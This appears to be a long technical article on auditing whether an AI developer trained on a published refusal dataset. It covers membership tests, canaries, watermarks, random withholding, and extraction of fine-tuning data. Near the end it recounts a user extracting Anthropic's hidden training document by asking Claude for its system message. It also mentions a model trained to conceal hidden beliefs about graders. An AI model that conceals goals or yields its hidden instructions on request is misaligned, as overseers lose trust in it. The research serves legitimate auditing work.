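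Spillover cancels out on average if the comparison texts are of the same kind as the tested texts, but otherwise it can invalidate a test. Stack Exchange posts that Banaei and colleagues never inserted gained just 0.0066. When the researchers compared 13 never-inserted arXiv papers with such posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more papers would not help, because they all share the same bias. Textbook cutoffs also failed. One would have flagged 1% of unused documents if their scores had centered on zero, but it flagged 48%.

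The same problems appear when researchers test ordinary datasets. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) applied three detection methods in 335 cases where they knew the answer and got 201 right. One method was Maini and colleagues' dataset inference, for which they used each dataset's official test questions as the comparison set. It indicated that Ai2 had trained three sizes of OLMo 2 on the training questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, when Ai2 had used neither. A likely reason is that the training and test questions differed in difficulty or style.

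Their most relevant result for a safety audit concerns PLLuM, a family of Polish language models. Dataset inference flagged all five base models they tested as trained on the developers' alignment data, although the developers used that data only at a later stage. It also often missed the supervised fine-tuning data in models trained on it. An auditor relying on these results would have certified base models that had not yet had the training and doubted some models that had.

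Formal guarantees don't remove the problem of false positives. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that limits the expected share of mistakes among the texts it flags. Banaei and colleagues, who applied a similar control, note that it depends on assumptions about the comparison texts.

### Why refusals are especially prone to false positives

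Membership tests are poor at distinguishing a training example from similar examples, and refusals resemble one another. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found or generated unused examples that resembled known training examples. The false positive rate on these examples was up to several thousand times the rate for the dataset as a whole. They concluded that the tests can identify a memorized group of similar examples but not which of them the developer used.

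Language models also learn from near-copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted 100-token sequences into the fine-tuning data of a small model. A membership test reached an AUC of 0.59 when a sequence appeared once and 0.90 when it appeared ten times. When nine of the ten copies each had four tokens changed, the AUC was still 0.87, and with 32 tokens changed it was 0.68. A developer that trained on thousands of its own refusals, many of them a few words away from published ones, could therefore leave much the same trace as a developer that used the published set.

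Tests that use only a model's written output have a related problem, because a model can complete a predictable text without having seen it. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, gave seven models the opening of each problem from a 2026 mathematics competition held after all seven had finished training. Given the first 80% of the words, the models completed 6.2% of the problems exactly, often because the missing part was a short request such as "Find m+n." Given 60% or less, they completed none. Many refusals are so short and conventional that a model could easily guess the rest from even the first half.

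Publishing the refusals can also raise a model's score indirectly. Developers copy public refusal sets into larger mixtures, as Ai2 did with CoCoNot, and others then reuse or rewrite those mixtures. A company might train on rewritten versions of the 20,000 refusals without using the originals. The published refusals would then probably score higher than the held-back ones, even if the dataset's makers had chosen at random which to hold back. Random selection removes differences in style between the two groups, but people can still adapt only the published group.

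A model can also inherit traces of a dataset from another model. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) studied distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*. Their tests on the student could detect some of the teacher's training data, even though that data had influenced the student only through the teacher. A company that trained on answers from somebody else's chatbot might therefore pass a test for training on a set of refusals that only the chatbot's developer had used.

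Comparing the finished model with its base model doesn't rule out any of these explanations if the similar refusals, rewritten data or chatbot answers entered during fine-tuning, because the comparison doesn't show which fine-tuning data raised the score.

### Synthetic comparison texts

If the makers of a dataset held nothing back from training, an auditor could try to generate a comparison set. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, developed a way to do this after finding that even carefully chosen real texts can fail. They collected 1,400 blog posts by one author, shuffled them and fine-tuned a small model on 450. They then ran ordinary dataset inference on posts the model had never seen, using other unseen posts as the comparison. The test gave false positives, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Each post had its own topic and vocabulary,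 so the two sets differed, and the difference tended to grow as the researchers took more passages from each post. A test on a refusal dataset could fail in the same way if its makers held back a few whole topics instead of individual examples.

Their alternative works as follows:

1. Cut the suspect texts into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them and divide them into two groups.
2. Fine-tune a separate language model, the generator, on one group.
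3. Split each passage in the other group into a beginning and an ending, and have the generator write a new ending. The real endings are the suspect set and the generated ones are the comparison set.
4. Train one classifier to distinguish real endings from generated ones by their text alone, and a second that also uses membership scores from the developer's model.
5. Conclude that the developer used the texts only if the second classifier does significantly better than the first.

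The last two steps are needed because generated text never exactly matches the original. The first classifier measures how far the texts differ, so any advantage of the second should come from training. Without this correction, the method indicated training whether or not it had occurred. The corrected method was right for the blog posts and for all 16 parts of the Pile that Zhao and colleagues tried, at a significance level of 0.05. Some results were close to that threshold, with p-values as low as 0.06 for unused data.

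The method needs a lot of text. When Zarzecki and colleagues gave the generator only 2,000 texts from each source, it wrote endings that a classifier could easily recognize. The method then detected none of the 16 cases where the model had trained on the data and falsely reported training in 4 of the 16 where it had not. With a generator trained on nearly all of each source, the method produced no false positives but detected only 7 of the 16 real cases. A set of 20,000 short refusals is probably closer to the smaller of these two scales.

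Refusals raise two further difficulties, which neither study tested. First, a generator trained on refusals will write close variants of them. If the developer did use the dataset, those variants should become more probable too, which would shrink the difference the test measures. Second, if the developer trained on other answers from the chatbot that wrote the published refusals, the real endings could gain more probability than the imitations. The text-only classifier could not correct for this, because the difference would arise in the developer's model and not in the texts.

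### Training with and without the dataset

Zhang and colleagues allow an exception when researchers can repeat the training with and without the data, because they can then measure the false positive rate directly on models trained without it. This is rarely practical for the main training run. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) rules out one method that needs reference models on the grounds that such training is too opaque and expensive to repeat.

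Fine-tuning takes much less computing than pretraining. Shilov and colleagues needed about two hours on one high-end chip to fine-tune a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 8.7 million tokens. A larger supervised stage, with as many examples as Tülu 3's, would cover about 1.9 billion tokens per run if the examples averaged 1,000 tokens and the developer went through them twice. The first stage of Olmo 3's main run covered 5.9 trillion. For models of the same size, the 19 comparison runs needed for a p-value of 0.05 would take about 0.6% as much computing as that stage, and the 99 needed for 0.01 about 3%.

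With a cooperative developer, the audit could go like this:

1. The developer hands over the base model, the fine-tuning recipe and all the fine-tuning data, or runs the training itself under supervision.
2. The auditor fine-tunes several copies of the base model without the 20,000 refusals and several with them, changing the random seed each time.
3. The auditor computes the average score of the same 20,000 refusals in every copy and in the released model.
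4. For any threshold, the share of "without" copies that pass estimates the false positive rate, and the share of "with" copies that pass estimates the power.

This follows Zhang and colleagues' definition because the texts stay fixed while the model varies. The auditor needs no comparison texts, so distribution shift between two sets of texts no longer matters. Stock phrases, refusals already in the base model and spillover from the rest of the fine-tuning data should affect both groups of copies alike. The "with" copies also show what score to expect from full use.

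The auditor could use fewer "without" copies if the scores follow a bell curve. With five copies, for instance, the released model must score about 4.1 standard deviations above their average for a 1% false positive rate. That may be achievable, because chance variation between runs can be small. Banaei and colleagues compared two OLMo 2 runs that used the same data in a different order. The log-probabilities of never-inserted documents differed by an average of only 0.0001 nats per token, versus 0.0221 for the effect of one exposure. But they tested only one pair of runs, and no one has measured the variation for refusals.

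The auditor must also decide what to train the "without" copies on instead of the published set. A developer that lies about using that set has probably trained on some refusals, perhaps cheaper ones of its own. If the "without" copies are trained on no refusals, that developer's model could score above them through spillover alone. The auditor should therefore train at least some of these copies on a different refusal set of similar size and style, ideally with responses from the same source.

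Experiments with distillation support using matched reference models, which reduce false positives on individual records but do not eliminate them. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested students that learned from a teacher's token-by-token feedback on their own answers. They reasoned that the base model was a poor comparison because training on any similar records can raise the same probabilities. They instead trained eight reference models on similar data that excluded the records in question, and looked for tokens to which the student assigned a higher probability than all eight did. The average AUC across 15 students was 0.875. The best earlier method for each student averaged 0.614 on its usual inputs and 0.826 when it scored the same freshly sampled answers. In one experiment, however, about 17% of the tokens with the largest gaps came from records that the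 student had not trained on.

The audit still depends on the developer's honesty about everything other than the refusals. A developer could train on a rewritten version of the refusal set and leave that version out of the data it hands over. The "without" copies would then score too low, and the released model would appear to have learned from the originals. The developer could also supply a base model from before the main run reached a web copy of the dataset, so that ordinary web training looked like deliberate fine-tuning. An honest developer can fail the audit if the refusals also appear elsewhere in its data, because the "without" copies will then learn them anyway.

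The auditor can look for such gaps by testing the "with" copies and the released model on many unrelated texts. If they behave differently, the recipe or the data is probably incomplete. Similar behavior is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, since a small omission might affect little except the refusals. The copies must also go through every later stage of training, including reinforcement learning, which costs more to repeat. If the auditor stops after supervised fine-tuning to save money, the copies will differ from the released model for reasons unrelated to the dataset.

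## The view that marks must be planted before training: canaries and watermarks

Training copies of a model with and without a dataset gives an auditor a false positive rate, but only if the developer is honest about its base model, its recipe and the rest of its data. Some researchers would rather mark the dataset before training starts, by making a random choice, building it into the data and recording it. If a developer never used the dataset, its model can't depend on that choice, so an auditor can calculate how often chance alone would produce a match.

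### Why a random draw makes the test valid

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to an article before posting it. Researchers call such planted text a canary. To test a model, the publisher measures the probability the model assigns to this number and to every other number the publisher could have drawn, then ranks them from most to least probable. A rank near the top suggests that the developer trained on the article.

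Let *X* be the set of possible canaries and |*X*| its size. If the auditor reports a detection whenever the planted canary ranks *k*-th or better, then

false positive rate ≤ *k* / |*X*|

This requires that somebody drew the canary uniformly at random from *X*, and that a model not trained on the canary is independent of the draw. The proof takes two lines:

1. In any given model, at most *k* members of *X* can rank *k*-th or better, so a uniformly drawn canary is one of them with probability at most *k*/|*X*|.
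2. This holds for every model that the developer might have produced without the canary, so it also holds on average across them.

If there were 1,000 possible canaries and the planted one ranks 10th or better, the probability of a false positive is at most 1%. The auditor needs no comparison models, because the model stays fixed and only the random choice of canary varies. If the set of possible canaries, *X*, is too large to rank in full, the auditor can rank the planted canary against a random sample of alternatives.

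The draw can also be a series of coin flips. *RepoMark* (2025) describes an earlier auditing method in which a dataset's owner makes two slightly different versions of each file, publishes one at random and keeps the other private. Suppose an auditor does this with 20 refusals and gives the chosen versions to a developer. If the developer doesn't train on them, its model will still favor one version of each refusal, but it will match the coin only half the time on average. The probability of 16 or more matches is

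(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.6%

This is the same bound as before. *X* contains the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 flips, and 6,196 of them agree with the model in at least 16 places. That proportion is exact even if the 20 refusals are nearly identical, because the coin flips are still independent. But similar wording can make real training harder to detect.

"Harry Potter" failed the independence condition because the published name spread to other pages. A random number hidden in a web page is unlikely to spread, but people copy and rewrite published refusals. An auditor can prevent this by giving the chosen versions to the developer privately.

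### How often a model must see a canary

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to catch copyists. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to books by inserting machine-written passages into public-domain books that were then used to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Passages of 100 tokens could be detected with an AUC of 0.75 if they appeared 1,000 times in a book, but passages that appeared 100 times could not be detected. Among the long, heavily repeated passages, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for predictable wording to 0.8 for unpredictable wording.

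These canaries had to leave a trace in a run of 3 trillion tokens. Zhang and colleagues also note that the study did not use a rank test, so it gives no bound on false positives. By contrast, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, drew a string at random, added it to many documents, and compared the model's loss on it with the loss on other random strings. In small models, longer strings made the test more sensitive, but marking more than about 200 documents helped little.

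Wei and colleagues then looked for a natural equivalent in BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Its training data included hashes, which are random-looking strings that software computes from files. BLOOM reliably gave a hash a higher probability than random alternatives if the hash occurred at least 90 times in the data. For one 128-character hash, 12 occurrences were enough.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

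A canary is a separate piece of text, whereas a data watermark runs through the whole of it. The most common kind works while a language model is writing the text:

1. Before each token, a program combines the previous few tokens with a secret key and feeds the result to a random number generator.
2. The generator puts a fixed share of the vocabulary, such as a quarter, on a "green" list and the rest on a "red" list. The lists change with the preceding tokens.
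3. The program raises the scores of the green tokens, and the model then chooses the next token as usual.

Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. Zhang and colleagues cite an example in which a passage had 28 green tokens when about 9 were expected. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

A model trained on marked text picks up some of this bias. After a run of tokens it saw in training, it tends to favor the token that was green in that text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) developed two tests for this bias in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. In the stronger test, which requires access to the model's predictions, the tester feeds the model marked text and counts how often its top prediction for the next token is green. With only a chat window, the tester collects new answers and counts the green tokens in them.

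They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 instructions and answers, some of them marked. Marking 1% of the data was enough for detection when the tester knew the marked texts, as an auditor who issued the data would. The p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ with access to the model's predictions and below 10⁻¹⁰ with chat answers alone. Without the exact texts, the tester needed 5% of the data marked to get a p-value below 10⁻⁵ from the predictions.

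Such extreme p-values are easy to get by mistake, because a model can repeat green tokens from marked text in its prompt, which looks like the effect of training. When Sander and colleagues did not exclude these repeats, the chat test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never trained on marked text. With the repeats excluded, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

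The choice of key can also cause false positives. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual formula with a rank test, which compares the score for the real key with the scores for a million random ones. Even so, one of the two keys in the paper's larger experiments tended to score high in models that had not trained on text marked with it. The *k*/|*X*| bound averages over all the keys that the auditor might have drawn, so it allows for a few unlucky ones. But an auditor who reused an unlucky key could get the same false positive from many similar models. It would be safer to draw a new key for each audit and, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest, to test it first on models known not to have trained on the data.

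### Marks that show up in a chatbot's answers

Developers of closed models often provide no probabilities, so some marks are designed to show up in ordinary answers. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invented a dish called Heritage Pie and drew its country and ingredients at random from lists. They continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on data that included 1,000 documents about the pie. When asked about the pie, the model gave the planted answers 76.5% of the time, far more often than chance would explain.

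In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) used pairs of ordinary words instead. They drew 250 pairs at random and had GPT-5 make small edits to a dataset so that the two words in a pair appeared together more often. To test a model, they collected 20,000 of its answers and checked whether words from the chosen pairs appeared together more often than words from other pairs. They bounded the false positive rate with the same argument as the rank test, using sets of word pairs in place of canaries.

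They fine-tuned four models only on marked questions and got a p-value below 0.05 in 58 of 60 runs. *TRACE*, a chat-only watermark described in *Leave No TRACE* (2025), reached that threshold in 36 of 60 runs, and the chat version of Sander and colleagues' test did so in 10.

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) went further and taught models a response that never appeared in the training data. The method picks a random secret prompt and response, then searches for other texts that would change a model's weights in nearly the same direction as the secret would. The test checks whether the tokens of the secret response are among the model's 20 most likely predictions, which some commercial services reveal.

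The table gives the main results. The p-values depend partly on how much text the researchers scored, so they are only a rough guide to which mark is strongest.

| Mark | Model | Amount of marked text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in books | 1.3 billion parameters, trained from scratch | 1,000 copies per book | AUC 0.75 |
| Hashes already in web posts | 176 billion, trained from scratch | At least 90 occurrences | Reliable at about 5% false positives |
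| Green tokens, 2024 | 7 billion, fine-tuned | 1% of the data | p below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Green tokens, 2026 | 1.7 billion, fine-tuned | 0.05% of tokens | AUC 0.57 |
| Green tokens, 2026 | 1.7 billion, fine-tuned | 6.3% of tokens | AUC 1.00 |
| Invented dish | 7 billion, trained further | 1,000 documents among 100 million tokens | 5.4 standard deviations from chance |
| Word pairs | 2 to 9 billion, fine-tuned | 3.3% of tokens | p below 0.05 in all four models |
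| Word pairs | 2 to 9 billion, fine-tuned | 0.7% of tokens | p below 0.05 in two of four models |
| Secret response | 1.4 billion, trained from scratch | Under 0.005% of tokens | p below 10⁻⁵⁵ |

A set of 20,000 refusals would be about 2% of the examples in a mixture like Tülu 3's, and a smaller share of the tokens if the refusals were short. The green-token and word-pair methods work only some of the time in this range.

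### Whether marks survive later training

A mark planted in the supervised stage has to survive any later training. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data that was 10% marked, then on human-written conversations. The average p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, so the trace was much weaker but still easy to detect. Cui and colleagues trained their model on trivia questions after it had learned about Heritage Pie, and the loss on the planted facts went from 5.4 standard deviations below the average for the alternatives to 4.6 below. *Leave No TRACE* also reports that its watermark withstood further training on large amounts of unmarked text.

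None of these follow-up stages used preference tuning or reinforcement learning, which developers often use to change how a model refuses. The best evidence on those two methods comes from the OLMo 2 twin study, in which most of the average effect of unmarked documents remained after both.

### How to mark a refusal without harming the model

Many of these marks would be unsuitable for safety data. If refusals ended in random strings, the model would learn to end its own refusals that way. Another mark from Wei and colleagues replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. When Huang and colleagues applied it to test questions, the accuracy of five models changed by an average of 5 to 6 percentage points. Invented facts could be dangerous, for example if a refusal to discuss methods of self-harm named a helpline that didn't exist. A developer would also have good reason not to let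 an outsider plant a secret response in its model.

Green tokens do less damage. The model that Sander and colleagues fine-tuned entirely on marked text averaged 15.7 on a set of benchmarks, and the one fine-tuned on unmarked text averaged 15.8. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that a model refused 0.8% of ordinary English questions when its answers were watermarked and 0.7% when they were not.

But a stock refusal can carry little of a watermark because its wording is so predictable. Sander and colleagues added 3 to the score of each green token, which multiplies the odds of a green token by e³, or about 20. If green tokens would otherwise have 25% of the probability, this raises their share to 87%. But when a single red token has 99.9% of the probability, as may happen halfway through "I can't help with that", the green share rises only from 0.1% to about 2%. *Leave No TRACE* likewise warns that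 short or highly predictable outputs weaken its signal.

Predictable text also makes a poor canary. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) planted canaries in fine-tuning data and kept only those whose endings had a perplexity between 28 and 110. A perplexity of 28 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 28 equally likely tokens. A refusal with an average log-probability of −1.2 per token, like the earlier example, has a perplexity of only 3.3.

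The two-version method avoids much of this difficulty because it can combine weak evidence from many refusals. The auditor writes two good refusals for each request, perhaps one that gives the reason first and one that offers a safe alternative first, and flips a coin to choose which one the developer receives. Since both are good, the mark doesn't make the refusals worse.

The auditor then checks which version gained more probability between the base model and the finished one. In the OLMo 2 twin study, the document used in training had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs. If issued refusals matched at the same rate, a model trained on 20 of them would produce at least 16 matches about 84% of the time. The rate would probably be lower, because two refusals of the same request are more alike than two documents and a real audit would have a less exact reference model. But the auditor can use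 up to 20,000 coin flips. By the usual approximation, detecting a match rate of 55% with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate would take about 620 flips, and detecting a rate of 51% would take about 15,500.

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of mark, because the developer has no written refusals to train on. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes an audit of whether a company uses customers' documents in this kind of training. The auditor opens accounts, uploads marked documents and rates the answers according to the marks. A safety audit could put the coin flips into the grading rule. For each of 20 kinds of harmful request, a coin would decide whether the grader gives slightly higher scores to refusals that start with a reason or to those that start with an alternative. The auditor could then use the chat window alone to count how many of the model's refusal styles match the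 coin flips.

### Issuing a random half of the examples

An auditor can also leave the refusals exactly as they are and randomize which ones the developer receives. Every ordinary example then acts as a canary. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) uses this design to check privacy guarantees, with a coin flip deciding whether each test example goes into the training data. Applied to safety fine-tuning, it could work like this:

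1. The developer finishes its base model and deposits a copy with the auditor.
2. The auditor collects 40,000 refusal examples, flips a coin for each and sends the developer the 20,000 or so that came up heads. A third party keeps a sealed list of the results.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model, completes all later training and deposits the version it will release.
4. The auditor measures how much the log-probability of each refusal rose between the two models, and subtracts the average rise for the withheld refusals from the average for the issued ones.
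5. A computer repeats the 40,000 coin flips 9,999 times and recalculates the difference each time. If the real difference ranks 50th among the 10,000, the p-value is 0.005.

Instead of the last two steps, the auditor can guess which examples the developer received. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, the auditor guesses that the highest-scoring examples were included and the lowest-scoring ones were left out, and makes no guess about the rest. If the developer used none of the examples, each guess has a 50% chance of being right, and the chance of getting at least 120 out of 200 right is about 0.3%.

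This design answers most objections to unplanted tests. The two halves differ in style and topic only by chance, which the test already allows for. Stock phrases and training on other refusals should raise scores on both halves alike. If the issued half stays private, nobody else can copy or rewrite it. The developer also can't have picked it up from the web during the main training run, because the auditor made the draw after that run ended. A positive result therefore also shows that the training happened after the base model was finished.

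Random withholding may also be more sensitive than a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on documents about fictional events and compared watermark tests with tests based on the model's loss. The loss tests that used no reference models had an AUC of at least 0.97 at every dose, while the watermark test had an AUC of 0.57 at the lowest dose. Loss tests usually lack unused texts of the same kind and a guaranteed false positive rate, and random withholding supplies both. However, refusals have much more in common than documents about different fictional events do, so the gap in loss between issued and withheld refusals would probably be smaller.

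The auditor can withhold fewer than half of the examples, because the calculation works for any random split. The estimates for unmarked data suggested that between a few dozen and a few hundred withheld examples would be enough, so an auditor could issue 20,000 of 21,000 examples and still have some left for a second audit. Choosing at random for each example is better than making one random choice for a whole collection. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a test that compares a released rewording of a dataset with rewordings that the owner keeps private. Huang and colleagues found that the test's false positive rate could exceed the nominal level, possibly because it treats documents marked with the same key as independent evidence.

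### Who should make the draw, and when

The auditor should choose the marks at random, after the developer has fixed the base model and before fine-tuning begins. The makers of a public dataset could instead mark it before release, which would let anyone with the key test any model, but a positive result might then come from a web crawl or someone's rewritten copy. Letting the developer choose would be worse, because it could finish training and then announce whichever marks its model happened to match.

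The developer can supply the examples. A company that considers its refusal data confidential could number its 40,000 examples, deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, and let the auditor's coin flips determine which half it may use. If it trained on both halves anyway, the difference between them would shrink and it would be more likely to fail the test. If it trained on neither, it would pass only by chance.

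The auditor should make a separate draw for each developer. If one developer then trained on another's examples or chatbot answers, its model would tend to match the other developer's draw instead of its own.

Using the responses as issued may be the hardest condition for the developer to meet. Replacing the responses, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, would erase any mark in the originals. Marking the prompts instead would help little, because fine-tuning usually trains the model to produce only the responses. A developer that needs its own format would have to rewrite the whole pool before the draw.

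### What a planted mark cannot show

A match proves that the developer trained on marked text, but not that it trained on the rest of the dataset. If only 500 of the 20,000 refusals carry marks, a developer that identifies them can train on those alone. Random withholding makes this harder because all the issued examples serve as canaries, but a developer that used a tenth of them could still pass, as it could in a test without planted marks. A match also doesn't show that the refusals influenced the model's behavior much.

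A failed test is also hard to interpret, because the developer may have lied, used a low learning rate or LoRA, or trained on refusals too predictable to leave a trace. When Sander and colleagues trained with a form of LoRA, the p-value rose from about 10⁻³² to 10⁻¹¹. The mark was still clearly detectable, but all of their data was marked, and a mark in 2% of a mixture is much easier to miss.

Nobody can plant a mark after training. *STAMP Your Content* and Huang and colleagues both describe this as a limit of all such methods, so an auditor can't use them on a model that has already been fine-tuned on unmarked data. Public collections such as WildJailbreak currently have the same problem, but an auditor could write two new responses to each of their prompts and flip a coin to choose which one to issue for the next model. Copies of the old responses on the web would not affect the false positive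 rate, because they can't depend on later coin flips.

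## Recovering the training material from the model itself

Even if the training data was unmarked, an auditor can look for it in the finished model. Models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, which can be strong evidence that the developer used it. An auditor who also has the base model can compare the two for changes that reveal what the fine-tuning was about, though these changes seldom identify one particular dataset.

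### Why a long match is unlikely to be chance

Suppose the auditor gives the model each of the 20,000 published requests and collects 50 answers to each, making a million answers. Some of them may match the published refusal exactly. Let *s* be the average log-probability per token that a model would give to the refusals if it had never trained on them. For refusals of *n* tokens, the expected number of chance matches is roughly

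1,000,000 × exp(*n* × *s*)

With *s* at −1.2, as in the earlier example, refusals of 10 tokens would produce about six chance matches. Refusals of 25 tokens would produce about 0.0000001, so a single match would be convincing. But if the 25-token refusals were stock phrases with an *s* of −0.2, they would produce about 6,700 chance matches. A few very predictable refusals can account for most of the expected chance matches, so the auditor should do the calculation for each refusal separately.

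The auditor has to estimate *s* from another model, but an error in the estimate hardly matters for a long and unusual passage. At 50 tokens and an *s* of −1.2, chance would still not be a plausible explanation even if the probability calculated from *s* were a billion times too low.

### When a match proves less

A model that completes a passage exactly may not have been trained on it if the text is easy to work out. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists passages that models completed exactly even though a filter had removed them from the training data, including the letters of the alphabet, a run of December dates and the first US presidents with their terms of office. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers gave a partly trained OLMo 2 1B the first 25 tokens of documents it had seen and checked whether it reproduced the next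 25 word for word. It did so for many of them, especially software licenses and other boilerplate.

Refusals also contain a lot of boilerplate. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), responses in safety datasets often open with a standard refusal and then give an explanation. An auditor should therefore ignore the opening and look for matches in the explanation, or in the request if the model can reproduce it.

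A match also doesn't show when the model learned the text. If the base model completes the same passages, the match isn't evidence of fine-tuning.

### Extracting fine-tuning data from open models

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found a simple way to make a model produce text like its fine-tuning data. Chat models use special markers to show where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin, and developers usually introduce these markers only after the main training run. The method exploits this association:

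1. Give the model only the markers that open a conversation and a user's turn, and let it write both the request and the response.
2. Repeat this many times.
3. Convert each output, and each example in the real fine-tuning data, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. Find the closest real example to each output, and count the output as memorized if the similarity is at least 0.95.

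Researchers generated a million outputs from OLMo 2 13B and compared them with the 939,000 examples in its supervised fine-tuning data. String matching, which they tried on 100,000 outputs, identified almost nothing as memorized. Comparing embeddings identified at least ten times as much. One output reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked solution but changed most of the multiple-choice options. Its similarity to the training example was 0.986 by embedding but only 0.699 by string matching.

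Embedding matches are weaker evidence for an auditor than exact matches, which are unlikely to occur by chance. Two refusals of similar requests might well have a similarity above 0.95 even if the developer trained on only one of them. Barbero and colleagues didn't need to rule this out because they were measuring how much a known dataset had leaked. An auditor would again need a comparison set, to count the matches for comparable refusals that the developer didn't use.

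The model was also more likely to reproduce examples that resembled text from its earlier training, and such examples are poor evidence of fine-tuning. It reproduced examples more often when they appeared in several versions. It might never reproduce a refusal that appeared only once, so failing to extract one is weak evidence that the developer didn't use it.

Results for reinforcement learning are more encouraging than those from likelihood tests on written solutions. Barbero and colleagues generated 100,000 outputs from Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and found some of the training questions word for word. The probability of some questions rose during training from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. If the same happens in safety training, an auditor might recover the list of harmful requests even if the developer had no fixed set of refusals.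 However, they measured this change only for questions used in training, so similar unused questions may also have become more probable.

The method works only if the auditor controls the markers. Companies that offer a model through a chat window add them automatically, so an auditor would need the developer's permission to send raw text.

### The Claude Opus 4.5 document

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss recovered training text from a closed model, Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.5, without any such permission. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes Weiss's account. Weiss asked the model for its system message, the hidden instructions that a company places before a conversation, and the output sometimes included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss at first thought the model might have made it up, as earlier Claude models had done with other sections,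 but then regenerated the response ten times and found no difference except one missing parenthetical remark.

The recovered document was about 14,000 tokens long and described the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude to have. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’*, Reddit users obtained snippets with identical wording.

This consistency made invention unlikely, because made-up text of that length would normally vary between attempts, but it was not conclusive. A model will repeat an invention almost exactly if the software always selects the most probable token. A document hidden in the system message would also come out the same way each time. An auditor should therefore vary the sampling settings and the wording of the request, and run the model with no system message.

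Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the output was "based on a real document and we did train Claude on it", including in supervised learning. Askell added that the extractions "aren't always completely accurate" but that most were close to the original. Outsiders can't easily check how close. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, but it is a later and much longer text than the one Weiss recovered. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at more than 35,000 tokens.

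The case shows that a closed commercial model can reproduce a long training document through ordinary use. Anthropic had not published the document, so the model could not plausibly have learned it from a web crawl, whereas it could have learned a public refusal dataset that way. An auditor could likewise make a web crawl an implausible source by asking a developer for training examples it has never released.

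The recovered document is weaker evidence about safety training as a whole. Askell's statement didn't say how often the model had trained on it, and a single text that a developer repeats many times is much easier to extract than 20,000 short refusals used once or twice. Anthropic also says that Claude uses the constitution to write synthetic training data, including responses and rankings of responses. Recovering the document doesn't reveal those examples, how many there were, or whether the training worked. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always follow the constitution.

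### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has the base model can search for the effects of fine-tuning without knowing what to look for. Several research groups developed ways to do this in 2025 and 2026, mostly to find hidden or unwanted behavior.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They compared the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens. They then translated this difference into words. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary". Adding a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations also made its output resemble the fine-tuning data.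 An AI agent used these clues to guess the subject of the fine-tuning.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, needed only the models' logits, which are the raw scores they give to each possible next token. For a token *v* after a text *x*, they computed

Δ(*v*, *x*) = logit of *v* in the fine-tuned model − logit of *v* in the base model

The researchers recorded the tokens that rose most at each position in a sample of web text, typically the top 100, and counted which tokens appeared on these lists most often. Their hardest test was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 beliefs about what AI graders prefer and to conceal them. "Chocolate" ranked near the top by this count, and one of the beliefs was that graders favor recipes containing it. The choice of text mattered, since a belief about Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish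 or multilingual text.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, used a similar difference to generate text. At each step, they scored the possible next tokens by

(1 + β) × log p(token | fine-tuned model) − β × log p(token | base model)

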